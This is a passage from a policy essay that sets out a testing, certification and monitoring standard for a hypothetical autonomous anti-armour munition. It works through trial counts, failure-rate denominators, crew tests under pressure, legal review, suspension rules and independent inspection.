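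They argue that this division doesn't work for highly autonomous systems. The software now makes decisions that a trained person used to make, but the people who train sailors don't know how to check training data. They propose a third approval, certifying that a system is safe to "operate itself". This is a reasonable addition as long as it doesn't replace the two existing approvals, and they intend to keep both.

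Each of the munition's four crew members must complete a course on what the munition mistakes for a tank, pass a test, and retake it every six months. The crew must also practise together, because mistakes can arise when one member passes information to another, as happened aboard USS Vincennes.

### Which failures count

The standard has to state the denominator for every failure rate, because the choice of denominator can make a rate look good. Suppose a munition makes 1,000 flights, attacks something on 200 of them and misidentifies its target in six of those attacks. It has misidentified its target on 0.6 percent of flights but in 3 percent of attacks.

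| Failure | Counted out of | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| In device trials, the munition attacks anything but an enemy armoured vehicle | Attacks in each kind of environment | Below 1% |
| The munition leaves its area or exceeds its time limit | All flights | Below 1% |
| The munition finds no target although one is there | Flights over areas with a target | 20% |
| The crew approves a launch that breaks the conditions | Requests that break the conditions | 10% |
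| Crew and munition together strike anything but an enemy armoured vehicle | All attacks | Below 2% |

If software mistakes an enemy supply truck for a tank and the weapon strikes it, the strike counts as a misidentification, even though the truck is a lawful target. The software may also mistake a civilian truck for a tank, and counting the strike as a success would hide that risk.

### A minimum for the device

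In each trial, a munition without a warhead flies over a field with armoured and other vehicles, some of them under netting or beside decoys, and chooses a target. To show with 95 percent confidence that the munition misidentifies fewer than 1 percent of its targets, the army needs the 299 failure-free trials calculated earlier in each kind of environment. Approval for farmland, desert, forest, mountains, snow and towns would take 6 × 299 = 1,794 trials, while approval for farmland and desert alone would take 598.

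Approving a weapon for fewer environments takes fewer trials, because success over a desert is little evidence of success over snow. If an army spread 299 trials across all six environments, it would have only about 50 in each. Fifty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in that environment is below about 6 percent.

A good munition is also more likely to pass a narrower test. If it misidentified one target in 1,000 everywhere, a tenth of the permitted rate, it would have about a 55 percent chance of completing 598 trials without a failure, but only about a 17 percent chance of completing 1,794.

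The army should name its two environments before the trials start. Suppose a munition misidentifies exactly 1 percent of targets in all six environments, so it should not pass in any. If the army tests it in all six and keeps only the good results, the munition has about a 26 percent chance of passing at least one test by luck.

The 1 percent limit might be too lax. The UK Ministry of Defence requires officials to consider the existing performance targets when AI replaces an older approach. If crews with remotely piloted drones misidentify 0.5 percent of their targets in the same conditions, the munition should have to do at least as well. To show that its rate is below 0.5 percent in both environments, the army would need 1,196 trials in total without a failure.

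### Crews under pressure

The army then has to test ordinary crews with the munition. A scenario by Persi Paoli and colleagues would suit this well. In it, an army wants to stop an enemy supply convoy at a canal bridge before it reaches a more populated area. Two armoured vehicles appear to be protecting two military trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One commercial vehicle, but nobody knows which one, carries special munitions or air-defence parts, and civilian traffic keeps mixing with the convoy.

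The scenario has seven variables, including the reliability of the intelligence, electronic interference and the time available. Each can be favourable, adverse or uncertain, which makes 2,187 combinations. No army will test them all with real crews. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting simply and adding complications gradually. Testers could start with everything favourable and change one variable at a time, which takes 15 versions of the scenario. They could then test the combinations most likely to cause trouble, such as jamming with a short deadline.

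In the test, each crew receives 20 requests to launch, ten of which break the conditions, for example because the map is a week old or a bus has joined the convoy. Testers jam the radio link during some requests and allow only two minutes for others. To pass, a crew has to refuse at least nine of the ten improper requests. It must also approve most of the proper ones, since otherwise a crew could pass by refusing every request.

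The army should choose the crews at random. If it tests 29 crews and all pass, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one crew in ten would fail.

The pressure matters because rushed crews can push the whole system over its error limit even when the munition has passed its own test. Suppose crews receive 100 requests, 30 of them improper because they are for roads with heavy traffic, where 9 percent of attacks are misidentifications, compared with 1 percent elsewhere. Every launch ends in an attack. Crews with time to check refuse 27 of the improper requests, launch 73 times and misidentify about one target, or 1.3 percent. Rushed crews refuse only ten, launch 90 times and misidentify about 2.5 targets, or 2.8 percent, which is above the limit.

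### Legal conditions

The standard requires a commander to judge proportionality before every launch, for the whole area and all 20 minutes. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether a weapon can verify, just before it strikes, that this judgement is still valid. This munition cannot, so the crew must watch the area and call it back if civilians arrive. If jamming cuts the link, the crew cannot call it back, and only the limits on time and area still constrain it.

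The state's legal review has to cover these procedures as well as the munition. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender, the Israeli program that marks suspected militants, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of a weapons review. It attributes the difficulty more to how people use such systems, including the speed and scale at which the systems produce targets. A review of this munition should therefore also examine how many launches a commander will have to judge in an hour.

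The crew has to keep a record of each launch, with the map it used, the commander's reasons and the munition's images.

### What the standard would forbid

The convoy in the scenario sets off in low light. The army tested the munition only by day, so even its best crew is not allowed to use it against this convoy. The army would need to run another 598 trials to get approval for night attacks in the same two environments.

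Suppose the convoy reaches the bridge at noon instead. With two armoured vehicles in the area, the traffic limit allows four other vehicles. The two military trucks count towards that limit, so more than two commercial vehicles would rule out a launch. The munition may never attack the commercial vehicle with the special cargo, although that may be the most valuable target. To attack it, the commander would need another weapon and better intelligence about which vehicle it is.

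The standard would bar an untrained unit from launching the munition, even on an empty road at noon. It would also bar everyone from using the munition if it had misidentified too many targets in its trials, because the crew cannot correct the munition's choice of target after losing the link to it.

These rules also address the worry that an army could excuse any failure by blaming the setting. The limits are written down before the launch, so whoever orders an attack in the wrong setting breaches them.

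### Monitoring in the field

Trials cannot reproduce everything an enemy does, so the army has to keep counting misidentifications after it starts using the munition. Suppose crews record 100 attacks and one misidentification. The observed rate is 1 percent, but the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 4.7 percent, because at that true rate the army would still have a 5 percent chance of seeing at most one misidentification in 100 attacks.

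The army might want to add these 100 attacks to the 299 trials from the same environment. One failure in 399 would lower the upper limit to about 1.2 percent. But combining them is valid only if combat resembles the trials, which is one of the things monitoring is supposed to check.

Often nobody will know what a munition hit. If the army can confirm only 60 of the 100 results, and one of those is a misidentification, the upper limit rises to about 7.7 percent. That limit holds only if the confirmed attacks are typical, and they may not be. Wrecks in territory the army later captures are easier to inspect than those behind enemy lines, and the munition may perform differently in the two places. The army should report the other 40 results as unknown, since counting them as successes would give it an incentive not to investigate.

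Some monitoring can take place on board. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, lists health monitoring and watchdogs (programs that detect when another part of the system has stopped working properly). The munition could similarly end its search if mud covers its camera. Such monitoring would not help with a decoy that the software classifies as a tank with high confidence.

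### Grounds for withdrawal

If an AI system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the UK Ministry of Defence requires its staff to take it out of use until somebody at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The standard for the munition would define those bounds in advance.

An army might suspend the munition after two misidentifications in a block of 100 attacks. If the true misidentification rate were 5 percent, this rule would lead to a suspension in about 96 percent of blocks. But if the true rate were 1 percent, it would still lead to one in about a quarter of blocks. With a threshold of four, needless suspensions would fall to about 2 percent of blocks, but the army would miss a true rate of 5 percent about a quarter of the time. The choice depends on how much harm a needless suspension would do. An army with other weapons against tanks can use the stricter threshold of two.

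Other grounds for suspension do not depend on a count:

- a munition keeps searching after its time limit
- the enemy finds a decoy or disguise that reliably fools the software
- somebody installs software that has not passed the tests
- commanders repeatedly launch outside the conditions, even if no civilian has been hurt.

Only officials outside the unit should be able to lift a suspension, after they have found the cause and tested the remedy.

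### Cost and secrecy

Spayne and colleagues write that autonomous systems often become far more expensive than the human alternative, and that the cost of assurance has stopped projects early. They draw on published literature and interviews with military and industry staff, but give no detailed accounts. For the invented munition, the assurance cost per munition depends mostly on how many the army buys. If each test flight costs £2,000, the 598 trials cost about £1.2 million, which adds about £120 to the price of each munition if the army buys 10,000, but about £12,000 if it buys 100. Given the cost, Spayne and colleagues suggest asking early whether a system needs to be autonomous. An army that needs only 100 munitions might do better with remotely piloted drones.

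Secrecy is a harder problem, because an enemy who learns that the munition is not approved for snow knows when its tanks are safer. Cools and Maathuis note that states may be reluctant to share details of autonomous weapons even with allies. A government could publish the structure of its standard and its rules for counting failures, and keep the limits and results secret. Persi Paoli and colleagues designed their scenarios so that states can compare how they would apply the law without disclosing sensitive capabilities. Such comparisons could show that one state would launch at the bridge and another would not, but inspectors would still need to see the secret results to judge whether either state's munition works.

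### New software and new crews

If the army updated the munition's software every month and repeated all the trials each time, it would need 7,176 flights a year. Collecting the changes into two releases a year and testing each one fully would take 1,196. Between releases, the army can respond to a newly discovered fault by narrowing the approval. If commanders learn that the software mistakes combine harvesters for tanks, they can stop using the munition over farmland during the harvest that same day, while engineers work on a correction.

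Newly discovered faults also affect the argument for the munition. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers keep finding new capabilities and failure modes, which change what a safety case has to cover. If the army had not thought of harvesters, it would have to add them to its trials and ask what other farm machinery it had overlooked.

Crews also change. If each member of a four-person crew has a 25 percent chance of leaving within a year, only about 32 percent of crews will stay intact that long. A certificate for the whole crew would soon be out of date, so the army should certify each person and repeat the group test whenever two members have changed.

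Officials who approve weapons also change jobs, and safety guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence describes written safety cases as a way to cope with high staff turnover. For AI, the law firm Burges Salmon describes British defence documents called "system cards", which record the risks and environment of a whole system because a record of the model alone is not enough. A short version could be packed in each crate of munitions, so that a new crew knows the approval does not cover use in snow, in towns or in the dark.

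### Wartime pressure

An army that is losing ground will not wait for 598 trials. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) reports that many armed forces are under pressure to buy and deploy AI faster. They are changing their procurement procedures and trying different ways to make sure the AI is lawful, safe and reliable.

One answer is a temporary approval with tighter limits. After 59 trials without a failure, the army can be 95 percent confident that the munition misidentifies fewer than 5 percent of its targets in that environment. It could then allow attacks only in an evacuated strip along the front, with no friendly vehicles nearby, and widen the area as evidence accumulates. Spayne and colleagues propose a similar interim accreditation, which becomes full after a long record of safe use and which officials may withdraw at any time. The drawback is that combat becomes part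 of the test, and anyone who stayed in the strip bears the risk.

Temporary approvals also tend to become permanent. Under the British directive, officials can adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the additional risk, and ethical risks may require trade-offs with military effectiveness. The standard for the munition would allow such adaptations for only three months, after which the approval would lapse unless the army had completed more trials.

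### Outside inspection

All these rules depend on people who may not want to enforce them. Under the British directive, the most serious ethical risks go to a senior civil servant in the ministry or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. This makes a senior person responsible for the decision, but the ministry that wants the weapon still judges its own evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* complains of a lack of evidence that military AI meets even basic principles of safety engineering. The armed forces may have evidence they haven't made public, but outsiders can't know whether they do.

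A government could give the job to inspectors who have security clearance, report to parliament, and whose careers do not depend on the armed forces. They would choose some of the test fields without telling the manufacturer, and compare a random sample of launch records with satellite images and reports from local hospitals. They would also need the power to stop the army from using the munition. Allies that buy the same munition could demand similar access as a condition of the sale. None of this would bind a government that refuses inspection, and no international body currently has the power to require it.
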